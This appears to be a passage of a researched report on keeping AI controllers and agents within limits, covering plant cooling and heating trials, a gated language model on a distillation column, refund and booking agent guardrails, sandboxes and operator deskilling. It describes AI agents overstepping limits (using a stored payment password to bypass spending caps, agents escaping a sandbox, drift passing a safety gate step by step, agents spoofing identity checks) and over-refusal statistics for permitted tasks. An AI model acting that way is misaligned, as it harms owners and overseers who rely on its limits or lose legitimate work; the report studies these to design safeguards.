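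Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators could achieve at their own sites. Sources also differ on whether the 2018 controller used reinforcement learning. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described it that way, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a primary source that rules out predictive control. Gamble and Gao describe a method in which networks predict the results of actions and a separate step picks one, which could well be predictive control.

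*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports live trials in ordinary buildings, run by DeepMind and Google with the building-management company Trane. The AI controller chose setpoints and switched cooling equipment on and off, within comfort and safety limits. In live A/B tests, it used about 9% less energy than conventional control at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are much smaller than Google's headline figures but more trustworthy, because the effects of weather or new equipment are less likely to be mistaken for the AI's savings in a live comparison than in a historical one. The survey notes that these were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

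Gao now runs Phaidra, which sells AI control to other companies. Its customer Merck, a drug company, measured a 16% energy saving when it first tried the system at one chiller plant of a vaccine factory in Pennsylvania. Merck had used the system for over two years by the time of Gao's interview. But Gao said that very few companies outside the biggest technology firms had reinforcement learning in production, mainly because they lacked the data. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

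### The Darmstadt heating trial

The AI at ENEOS replaced repetitive manual work, but the one tested at the Technical University of Darmstadt had to compete with an existing set of control rules, and it fared much worse. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trial, which took place on the heating network of the university's research factory. The network has a boiler, a heat store that the controller can charge and discharge, and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. A good controller would supply enough heat while running those units when electricity is expensive.

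The trial was a good example of a bounded deployment. Every three minutes the AI chose one of three modes for each of four components, so it had only 81 combinations to choose from. Each heat-and-power unit had to run for at least three hours once it had started. Local controllers still handled the pumps and valves. During production, the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank had to stay between 45°C and 85°C. If it left that range, the old rules took over from the AI until the temperature returned.

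The AI trained on a simulator that the researchers had adjusted to match real measurements. Over a two-day check, the simulator's total electricity figure was within 6% of the measured one, and its gas figure was within 5%. The AI comfortably beat the rules on most measures in the simulator, but not in the factory.

| Measure | Rules, 90 simulated days | AI, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | AI, 3 real days |
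|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time, as a measure of wear (hours; longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The AI controller cut costs by 18% in simulation but raised them by about 4% in the factory, where the temperature shortfall was three times as large as under the rule-based controller. Only emissions were still slightly better. The trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the small difference in cost could easily be due to chance. The larger temperature shortfall is less likely to be.

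Lademann and colleagues found that the AI kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never used the second heat-and-power unit. This steadied the network but did not exploit changes in electricity prices. The AI had no forecasts of prices or demand, and its training may have given too little weight to later gains. But it behaved the same way in the simulator and still beat the rules there, so these weaknesses can't fully explain why it lost its advantage in the plant. The simulator is a more likely cause. When the researchers fitted it to the measurements, several of its parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the simulator or the measurements were wrong.

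The controller was nevertheless stable. A deployment is safe if its limits hold even when the AI performs badly, but it is worthwhile only if the AI outperforms the fallback by enough to justify the cost of the simulator, training and supervision. Good safeguards don't make an AI worthwhile, and they can let poor performance go unnoticed. For example, a network with a target of 70°C can run 3.5 degrees too cool without coming near the 45°C limit that would return control to the rules.

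Much of the difference between Darmstadt and Yokkaichi is probably due to how well each plant could be controlled without AI. ENEOS staff say that the AI can operate both valves at the same time and a person can't, so there was plenty of room for improvement. ENEOS also spent six months comparing the AI's advice with the behaviour of the real column, which gave it a chance to catch faults that the simulator had missed. A company that skips this stage could end up with an AI that is safe but performs slightly worse than the rules it replaced.

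### Rare accidents and short records

An ENEOS employee put the reliability of the controller at 100%. Four years without a problem are consistent with that, but they are also consistent with a fairly dangerous controller. Suppose a controller drives a plant towards an accident at random times, r times a year on average. The chance that this never happens in T years is

P(none) = e^(−rT)

If dangerous events occur independently at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which is 5% when rT is about 3. After four years without a dangerous event, an engineer can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.75 a year, or one event every 16 months. Ruling out rates above one event in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years of operation without one, for example 1,000 similar plants running for 30 years each, which is more than a handful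 of sites can provide.

The safety case at ENEOS therefore has to rest on the limits, the interlocks and the ability to go back to manual control. The controller's clean record is also little evidence of how well those work, because nobody tested the takeover procedure during the 35 days without a takeover. Engineers would learn more about going back to manual control by deliberately switching the AI off on an ordinary day and measuring what happened.

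The published cases probably went better than average, because a company that abandons an AI controller has little reason to announce it. None of them involves a frontier model. Engineers trained these controllers for particular equipment, so the cases are more direct evidence for narrow training than for limiting a general model to a short list of permitted actions.

Simulated tests can cover far more conditions than a few years of operation. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) notes that learned controllers often beat conventional ones in simulation but rarely reach production where safety is critical. It proposes a test that runs a trained controller through simulated noise, delays and drift, concentrating on conditions close to those in which the controller starts to fail. The test then approves the controller, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, the plant keeps its conventional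 controller.

For this test, a controller is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the scenarios it might meet in service. In simulations of a paper mill and a standard benchmark chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers that the test approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method. The test would be useful for screening controllers where a failure would only waste paper or steam, but its error rate and the failure rate it allows are both far too high for it to replace an interlock against explosions. The scenarios also have to resemble the real plant, and the Darmstadt simulator seemed accurate enough until the trial showed otherwise.

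### The 2025 guidance on leaving AI control

In December 2025, CISA and partner government agencies in Australia and other allied countries published voluntary guidance that asks owners to plan how they would return from AI to conventional automation or manual control. It also asks them to add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety and emergency procedures, including how staff would bypass or replace the AI. The guidance advises owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI, much as ENEOS did.

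The agencies also recommend setting thresholds for going back to a system without AI, such as a minimum acceptable level of performance or safety. The Darmstadt trial had a threshold for safety but apparently none for performance. A rule that restored the old controller whenever the heat supply stayed more than two degrees too cool for an hour might have reduced the trial's losses. The agencies leave such numbers to owners, which is reasonable because plants differ so much, but an owner could set a threshold so loose that the plant never reaches it.

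The agencies also want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI may be too slow for some control tasks. When an AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest having safety thresholds or readings from other sensors trigger a human decision.

Taken strictly, this would count against ENEOS, the best case on record, because nobody there approves each valve movement. If operators had to approve every one, they would be doing the same work as in the six-month advice period, and much of the AI's benefit would be lost. But the agencies say "limit", which stops short of a ban. Under a sensible reading, an AI could make routine adjustments within tested limits, but any change to those limits or to the control logic would need a person's approval.

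Google's design conflicts more clearly with another part of the guidance. The agencies prefer plants to send data out to an AI without giving it a permanent connection back in, since an attacker could use that connection too. Google's AI ran in the cloud and sent commands back every five minutes. Gao remembers standing in a 90-megawatt data centre and watching a chiller the size of a bus start up as a colleague typed on a laptop. An intruder with the same access could presumably have started it too, within whatever limits the local control system enforced. A company can avoid that connection by running the AI on a computer inside the plant, which Yokogawa has offered as a commercial service since 2023.

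## Whether the limits hold for language models, fixed-purpose agents and sandboxes

Engineers trained the controllers at Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Darmstadt for one plant each. A general language model can attempt the same job without such training, because it can read a description of the process and reply with setpoints. Most of the evidence so far on whether a plant's safeguards work when such a model is in control comes from simulations. Researchers have also begun to test similar safeguards on software agents that book flights or edit medical records.

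### A language model supervising a distillation column

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash choose setpoints for a simulated 40-stage distillation column. Every five minutes, the model received the column's measurements and proposed a purity target for the product at each end. A conventional predictive controller then adjusted the flows to reach those targets, so the language model never controlled the valves directly.

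In some runs, a gate checked each proposal first. It copied the column's current state, simulated the next 30 minutes with the proposed targets, and tested the result against nine constraints on purities, liquid levels and flows. If the result broke any of them, the gate rejected the proposal and kept the last accepted targets. The gate contains no learned component, which fits the official advice to keep language models out of safety decisions.

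Rosenthal first compared the language model without the gate to the predictive controller alone, using the 95th percentile of total deviation from specification over a run, a level that one run in twenty exceeds. The model's deviation was about 0.36 times the controller's when the column started far from specification. It was about ten times the controller's, or 16 times at the upper end of the confidence interval, when the column started on specification and the feed then changed.

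The conventional controller relies on a linear approximation of the column, which becomes inaccurate when conditions change a lot. A language model supervising the controller can help then by picking new targets along the way. The approximation is good when the column is close to the specification, and the language model mostly interferes with the controller.

The language model's advantage far from specification is less certain than its disadvantage near it. About 416 of the 800 runs that started far from specification did not finish with DeepSeek's model, and 767 of 800 did not finish with a second model, Nemotron-3-Super. Rosenthal also didn't test conventional controllers that adjust to changing conditions, which might have closed the gap. Near the specification, both language models did worse than the conventional controller, although Nemotron's error was only about twice as large. Rosenthal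 recommends conventional control for normal running and a gated language model only for large changes, but has not yet tested that combination.

### Small steps that each passed the gate

The worst failures near the specification happened because Rosenthal's prompt instructed the model to minimise the error without specifying what the error was measured from. At one operating point, after the feed rose by 20%, the model treated the column's disturbed state as the new target in six runs out of ten. The model moved its target towards the current purity, the column followed, and the model did the same five minutes later.

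The gate cut the near-worst error at this operating point from 11.5 to 0.77, but it could not undo the drift. Each early step was small, and the simulated column stayed within all nine constraints for the next 30 minutes, so the gate accepted it. By the time the gate blocked a proposal, the last accepted target was already far from the specification, and the gate held the column there. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to specification within the hour.

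The theorem by Wan and colleagues requires every permitted action to leave the plant in a state from which a proven fallback can recover. Rosenthal's gate does not meet this requirement, because it checks only that the plant stays within its limits for half an hour, and its fallback is the last target it accepted.

Adding one instruction to clear up the ambiguity stopped the drift in all ten runs. The median error fell from 6.4 to 0.13, compared with 0.49 for the gate alone. The clearer prompt reduced the error more than the gate did, but Rosenthal could write it only after finding the problem, whereas the gate limited the damage without anyone having anticipated the mistake.

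Both results come from a gate whose copy of the simulated column used the same equations as the column itself and started from exactly the same state. A copy of a real plant would contain errors like those that probably spoiled the Darmstadt trial.

### Why the gate blocked 590 proposals

In a larger set of 200 gated runs, the language model made 1,839 proposals and the gate blocked 590 of them. It blocked 534 because the specification was equal to a safety limit, and few because of drift. The product at the top was supposed to be 99% pure, and the gate's upper limit for its purity was also 99%. After an ordinary change in the feed, the column tended to settle above 99% by up to 0.06 of a percentage point. The gate then rejected almost anything the model proposed, including the specification itself.

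Rosenthal also sorted the 590 blocks by their effect. In 318 cases the gate replaced a harmful proposal with the specification. In 221 it replaced the specification with itself, which changed nothing. The other 51 blocks ended the run, because the gate had not yet accepted any target to fall back on.

The figures of 534 and 318 overlap, because one counts causes and the other counts effects. Their sum exceeds 590 by 262, so at least 262 blocks belong to both groups. In those cases the model proposed something worse than the specification while the column was already slightly over the limit. The gate would probably have stopped a good proposal too.

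This still improved control. When the feed fell by 20% at the column's normal operating point, the median error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it. The gate blocked eleven of the twelve proposals in each of these runs, so the language model had almost no influence. The improvement shows that holding the specification was better than following the model, but it is little evidence that the gate can tell good proposals from bad ones.

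At another operating point, with a low feed rate, the same coincidence made the column impossible to run. The gate rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, although the model had proposed exactly the specification and had behaved well at this operating point without a gate. A target slightly inside the limit, such as 98.9%, would probably have avoided most of these blocks. Rosenthal recommends such a margin but didn't test one. Plants often earn most when they run close to a limit, so owners will be tempted to leave the margin out.

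### Plant features in software

Most of the features that let people take over a plant have a counterpart in software agents, although a gate around an agent cannot rely on pressures or temperatures.

| Feature of a plant | Counterpart in software | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured state | Records of orders, balances and files | Work that no record describes, such as a negotiation |
| Operating envelope | A list of permitted actions, with limits on amounts and rates | A tool that can run any command |
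| Safe state | Stopping, then rolling back to a saved version | Payments, sent messages, deleted backups |
| Time to respond | A delay before an action takes effect | Actions that take effect at once |
| Manual baseline | The earlier human procedure and people who can still follow it | Staff who have left, or work that people never did |
| No other route to the equipment | Only the passwords and network links that the job needs | Spare passwords, open internet access |

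The operating envelope is the loosest match. In software, as in a plant, whether an action is safe depends on the current state. For example, deleting a file may be disastrous unless a copy exists. A list of permitted actions therefore isn't enough, and each action needs conditions that software can check against the records.

The ability to roll back can also be lost without any visible failure. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an invented case in which an agent has to keep a database's disks less than 80% full. It finds a backup disk at 95% and a folder labelled "active", misunderstands the label, and empties the folder. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, but the folder held the only copies staff could use to restore the database. The database keeps working, much as a plant keeps working after somebody disconnects an interlock.

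He and Yu argue that fixed rules can't catch such mistakes because they ignore context. That is true of rules that check only a command's form and the agent's permissions. A rule forbidding agents to delete restore points would have worked, and it is easy to write once somebody has thought of the danger.

Their own proposal is a panel of different AI models that vote on each change. In tests on simulated infrastructure changes, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe ones, compared with 18.5% for a single model. This is a large improvement, but each unsafe change still has a small chance of approval. If the panel's errors were independent, an agent that proposed 100 unsafe changes would get at least one approved about 26% of the time.

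### A refund agent with a spending cap

Suppose an online shop lets a language model handle refunds. The model can look up an order, refund it, or pass the case to a member of staff. Before any money moves, ordinary code in the refund tool checks four things:

- the order belongs to the customer who is logged in;
- the refund is no larger than the price paid;
- refunds on that order come to no more than $50 in total;
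- all refunds that day come to no more than $2,000.

Anything else goes to staff. The third rule applies to the whole order rather than to each payment, because otherwise a customer could persuade the agent to pay $50 four times.

If staff review the refunds at the end of every third day, the most the shop can lose before they notice a fault is

3 days × $2,000 = $6,000

Like the switch point for the heated tank, this figure doesn't depend on the model's skill or motives. Without the daily cap, a shop with 10,000 refundable orders could lose $500,000.

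The agent also has a safe state, because switching it off only makes customers wait longer. A refund is hard to recover once it reaches a customer's bank, so the shop could hold each payment until the next morning to give staff time to cancel it. The manual baseline is the procedure staff used before the agent. At 300 requests a day and four minutes each, it takes 20 hours of work a day, so the shop needs three people who still know how to do it.

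The caps don't make the agent good at its job. Without breaking a rule, it could waste $2,000 a day on undeserved refunds or turn down every honest customer. Code also can't check everything the agent promises in its messages.

Now suppose the shop gives the same model internet access and a shell, which lets it run any command on its computer. The shop keeps the four rules in the refund tool. If the computer also stores the password for the payment system, the agent can pay customers directly or change the cap. It might do this just to clear a backlog of complaints. The possible loss is then no longer limited to $6,000, because the no-bypass condition fails. It depends on everything the password gives access to.

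The shop could restore the limit by moving the shell to a computer with no payment password and no connection to the payment system. It would still have to work out what else the agent could damage from there. An instruction not to touch the payment system would be a poor substitute. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey research on agent security in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* and conclude that boundaries work better when the system's structure enforces them than when a prompt describes them.

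### Rules that ordinary code can enforce

The four refund checks are symbolic guardrails, a term Hong, She and colleagues (2026) use in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* for fixed rules that ordinary code applies before an agent's action goes ahead. They asked how many of an agent's safety and security requirements could be written as such rules.

Of 80 sets of tests for the safety or security of agents, 85% stated no requirements at all or only broad goals, such as refusing anything unsafe. Only five, all for agents with a fixed purpose, had precise rules for the agent's work as a whole. None of the 55 sets for general-purpose agents had such rules. This is what one would expect from the comparison with plants, since nobody can list the limits of a job with no fixed scope.

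Hong and colleagues examined the rules for three fixed-purpose agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. For 95% of those, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The medical rules are weaker evidence than the others because language models wrote them.

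| Agent, running on GPT-5 | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Without guardrails the agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks, even though their prompts contained the rules. The rate depended on the model, the tools and whether the simulated user was trying to manipulate the agent. With guardrails there were necessarily no such violations, because the code rejected every action that broke a rule it covered. It is more informative that the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. The airline agent's gain could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of a loss. When the code blocked an action, it returned the broken rule to the agent, which could often find a permitted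 way to finish.

Retries are harmless here, as at the heated tank, because a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request. But the rule has to use facts that the agent can't invent. In one of the examples, the agent supplies the customer's identity, and the code compares it with the name on the ticket. An agent could pass this check by supplying the ticket holder's identity. The shop's refund tool avoids this by taking the identity from the login.

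Narrower tools helped even without the rules. When the medical assistant could send almost any request to the records system, it broke a rule in 39% of tasks. Replacing the general tools with eight specific ones reduced this to 23%. When users tried to manipulate the assistant, it broke a rule in 78% of tasks with the general tools and 62% with the specific ones, so an agent with a short list of tools still needs checks on how it uses them.

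Code couldn't enforce the other 26% of requirements, such as staying neutral in tone, not making up information, and offering compensation only to customers who explicitly ask for it. A company can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can check. For example, it could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". This would stop improper offers but also turn away customers who asked in other words.

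### Models that judge by appearances

A company could skip the written rules and rely on the model to recognise what it may do. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They built 2,787 families of tasks, each containing four versions of the same job with the same tools. The two most important versions are one that looks risky but that the agent has permission to do, and one that looks routine but involves something the agent has no permission to do. They ran 17 combinations of models and agent software on 1,000 of the families.

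| Model | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Grok-4.5 | 52.0% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The best models stopped nearly everything they should have stopped, but they also left much of the permitted work undone. A company frustrated by this caution may switch to a model like the last one in the table, which let through a third of the unauthorised actions. The tools were simulated and other AI models did the scoring, although human scorers mostly agreed with them. Newer models from several of these developers may do better.

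Yang and colleagues improved the results by training a small model to revise an agent's reasoning just before each action. Across ten combinations, agents on average completed 18.2 percentage points more of the risky-looking authorised tasks and blocked 5.4 points more of the routine-looking unauthorised actions. GPT-5.5's completion rate doubled to 57.8%, and it still blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions. But its safety score across all four versions of the tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The small model is also a learned component, so it can't provide the kind of guarantee that a gate can.

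They also tried GuardAgent, a system in which a language model writes checking code for each task. With GPT-5.5, it cut the completion rate from 28.7% to 18.2%. The airline and medical agents, by contrast, lost no performance under checks that researchers had programmed in advance. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a plausible reason is that checks work well when the permission is already in a record, such as a ticket or an order. In open-ended work, a person or a system has to decide during the job what the agent may do.

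### Sandboxes

A sandbox looks like the easiest way to give open-ended work the features of a process plant. An agent can run any command on a disposable computer, and if it ruins everything, engineers delete the computer and start a new one. As long as nothing leaves the sandbox, they can undo everything the agent did, and nobody has to list the permitted actions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents reached outside systems. Calling an environment a sandbox is therefore no evidence that it meets the no-bypass condition. Engineers have to test the barrier against an agent at least as skilled as the one they put inside, and they should repeat the test when they install a better model. They can also limit the damage from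 an escape by keeping passwords and links to important systems off the sandbox's computers.

The work also has to leave the sandbox eventually. Suppose an agent writes a billing program in perfect isolation and a company installs it. The program then runs with the company's permissions, and the sandbox no longer limits what it can do. This matters little if people can check the result completely, as with Sha's sorted list or a mathematical proof in a form that a small program can verify. But tests of a billing program cover only the faults somebody thought to look for. The company can reduce the risk by using the program for a few customers first and keeping the old program ready.

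### Removing a skill from a general model

Only permissions keep the refund agent narrow, whereas a model trained to be narrow lacks other skills altogether. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried a limited version of narrow training with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material on cyberattacks from two stages of training, including the reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general programming.

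The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version that had kept the material scored 90.5%. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that the new model still beat its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing a model that would push the limits of hacking ability further.

The model remained general. According to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it scored 65.7% on a test of independent work at a command line, close to the 66.4% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its generality probably explains why the removal had such a limited effect, since much of the skill of breaking into software lies in understanding it. If one subject is deleted from a general model's training, the model might still work it out from the rest.

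Moonshot had a good reason to try, because it publishes the model's weights. Whoever downloads them decides what the model is permitted to do, so Moonshot can't set limits after training. Even limits set in training may not last, because users can train the model further on the missing material.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can combine the two methods. The refund shop could use a small model trained on customer service and keep the spending caps. Together, these would give it some protection even if somebody left a password where the agent could find it.

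### Software roles that keep the plant's features

Agents for refunds, bookings and car settings can keep all six features if the company enforces the limits in code and retains people who can do the work. A language model that proposes setpoints for a column can also keep them, because the control loops and interlocks beneath it stay in place and the plant can run without it. However, Rosenthal's results cast doubt on whether the model is worth having in normal operation.

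Assistants for medical records are a harder case. Code could enforce only 34 of their 57 requirements, and ten of those need a medical expert to write the rule first, such as a list of the correct dosage units for each drug. An assistant that only retrieves records could meet the standard more easily than one that orders medication, because nobody can roll back a dose that a patient has taken.

Programming agents keep the features as long as their code runs only in a sandbox it can't escape. Agents that manage live computer systems can keep some of the features if they are limited to a few reversible operations, such as restarting a named server, and can't touch the backups. If they have an unrestricted command line, the limits on what they can do are no longer known, and it may be impossible to roll back their changes.

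General agents with a browser, an email account and a shell lose most of the features at once. Testing them beforehand also helps less than it would with a refund agent. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, explains why. The same starting point can lead to different actions, goals such as "escalate appropriately" have no exact meaning, and an agent's behaviour can change as its memory fills up. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with whether test results stay valid over time.

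Groups of agents that share a memory are even harder to take over. Jing and colleagues point out that a false or malicious entry in that memory can spread from one agent to the next, which makes rollback much harder than with a single agent. If staff restore one agent to yesterday's version, it may pick up the same entry again from the others.

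## Whether people can still take over after years of reliable AI

The fallback for the AI at Yokkaichi is still an operator working the valves by hand. Anyone who joined the crew after 2022 may never have done that for a whole shift. This reliance on manual skill is probably the weakest part of using process plants as a model for AI, because operators can lose the skill over several years without any instrument on the panel showing it.

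### Three kinds of fallback

At Darmstadt the old control rules took over automatically, in the simulated distillation plant an interlock stops everything, and at Yokkaichi a person takes over. Only the Yokkaichi arrangement depends directly on practised skill. Control rules don't get worse from lack of use, and an interlock that nobody has needed for ten years should still work if technicians have kept testing it.

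After an automatic fallback takes over, people still have to choose new setpoints when the feed changes. If the plant shuts down, they have to find the fault, repair it and restart the plant. They usually have more time for this than in an emergency, and they can call an expert, so lost skill is less dangerous here. It may still be expensive, and a hospital or a power grid can't stay stopped for long.

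### Doctors who lose the AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology covered four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. It compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

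According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than AI may have caused it. The examinations were not randomly assigned, so the patients or the season may have differed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

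A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
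|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the inexperienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the start. But three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%.

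The trials also measured doctors' performance at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers checked their work without it. The Norwegian doctors no longer had the AI, and had time to get back into the habit of searching for themselves. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would help a hospital that gives up AI altogether, but it would help less with takeover, which happens in the first minutes after somebody switches the AI off. The Polish design is closer to that situation.

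Learning with AI isn't necessarily harmful either. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI went on to do better on quality measures, although the study had only six doctors. None of these studies followed people through several years of reliable AI.

### Pilots without the flight computer

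Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, mostly in aircraft with a flight computer.

The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. When they flew the arrival without autopilot or computed steering guidance, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments. Their navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing if they couldn't see the runway, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

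Casner and colleagues also disabled the warnings and made instruments fail, and the pilots found it easier to notice a fault than to handle it. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings became false, 15 set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it doesn't show how much of this was a loss of skill they once had. But pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that people lose track of a flight when a computer is tracking it for them.

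Pilots' hand-flying skills fade somewhat. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 randomly selected pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Pilots also judge their own decline poorly. The 30 pilots Gillen tested for *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) believed they were still highly skilled, but they flew basic manoeuvres below the standard for an airline licence.

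A plant operator's job is more like navigating a plane than steering it. Opening a valve takes no dexterity, but it is hard to know which valve to open, how far to open it, and whether to believe the level reading. Pilots retained this kind of skill least well.

### What nobody has measured in plants

No one seems to have published measurements of plant operators' manual skill after years of AI control. The closest evidence is an experiment with students, discussed in *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills*, a podcast episode from the trade magazine Chemical Processing. The students worked with advanced process control, the family of software that includes the supervisory optimizers in refineries. Their skill dropped almost immediately and then levelled off. The speaker expects the same pattern in real operators, but not the same numbers.

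The loss appeared almost at once, so forgetting is unlikely to be the cause. The students more likely stopped following the process closely, as the pilots whose minds wandered did. If so, an operator who practises every month could still be slow to take over, because they may not know what the plant is doing at that moment.

ENEOS could test fairly cheaply whether its operators can still take over. On randomly chosen shifts, when conditions were calm, a supervisor would switch off the AI without warning the operator, leaving the alarms and interlocks working as usual. The engineers would record how long the operator took to steady the column, how far the level strayed from the 5% band the AI aims for, and how much steam the shift used and off-specification product it made. They could compare the results with plant records from before 2022, and compare operators who ran the column by hand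 then with operators who never did.

Engineers would have to use a simulator to test how operators handle faults, since nobody should break a sensor on a live column as an experiment. They could also log what operators look up and adjust in the simulator. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, explored whether such records can predict correct responses to alarms. If they can, operators would not have to wear eye trackers and electrode caps.

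If 20 operators each take over once and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Even the modest credit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives to operators assumes that they fail no more than one time in ten. Showing that with the same confidence would take 29 independent successes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

### The San Francisco power cut

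There can also be too few people to take over, even if they are all skilled. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go, and wait until somebody answers.

Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars operated reasonably well for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

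The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that day, a figure some news reports mistook for the number of cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Not every stop involved a dark traffic signal, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A Waymo spokesman told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 vehicles and that emergency workers had moved two more.

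*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives a less favourable account. It lists 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. City records show at least four cases in which emergency workers moved cars themselves, twice as many as Waymo knew of. The agency warns that its staff had more urgent work that evening than documenting robotaxis, and that it can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut.

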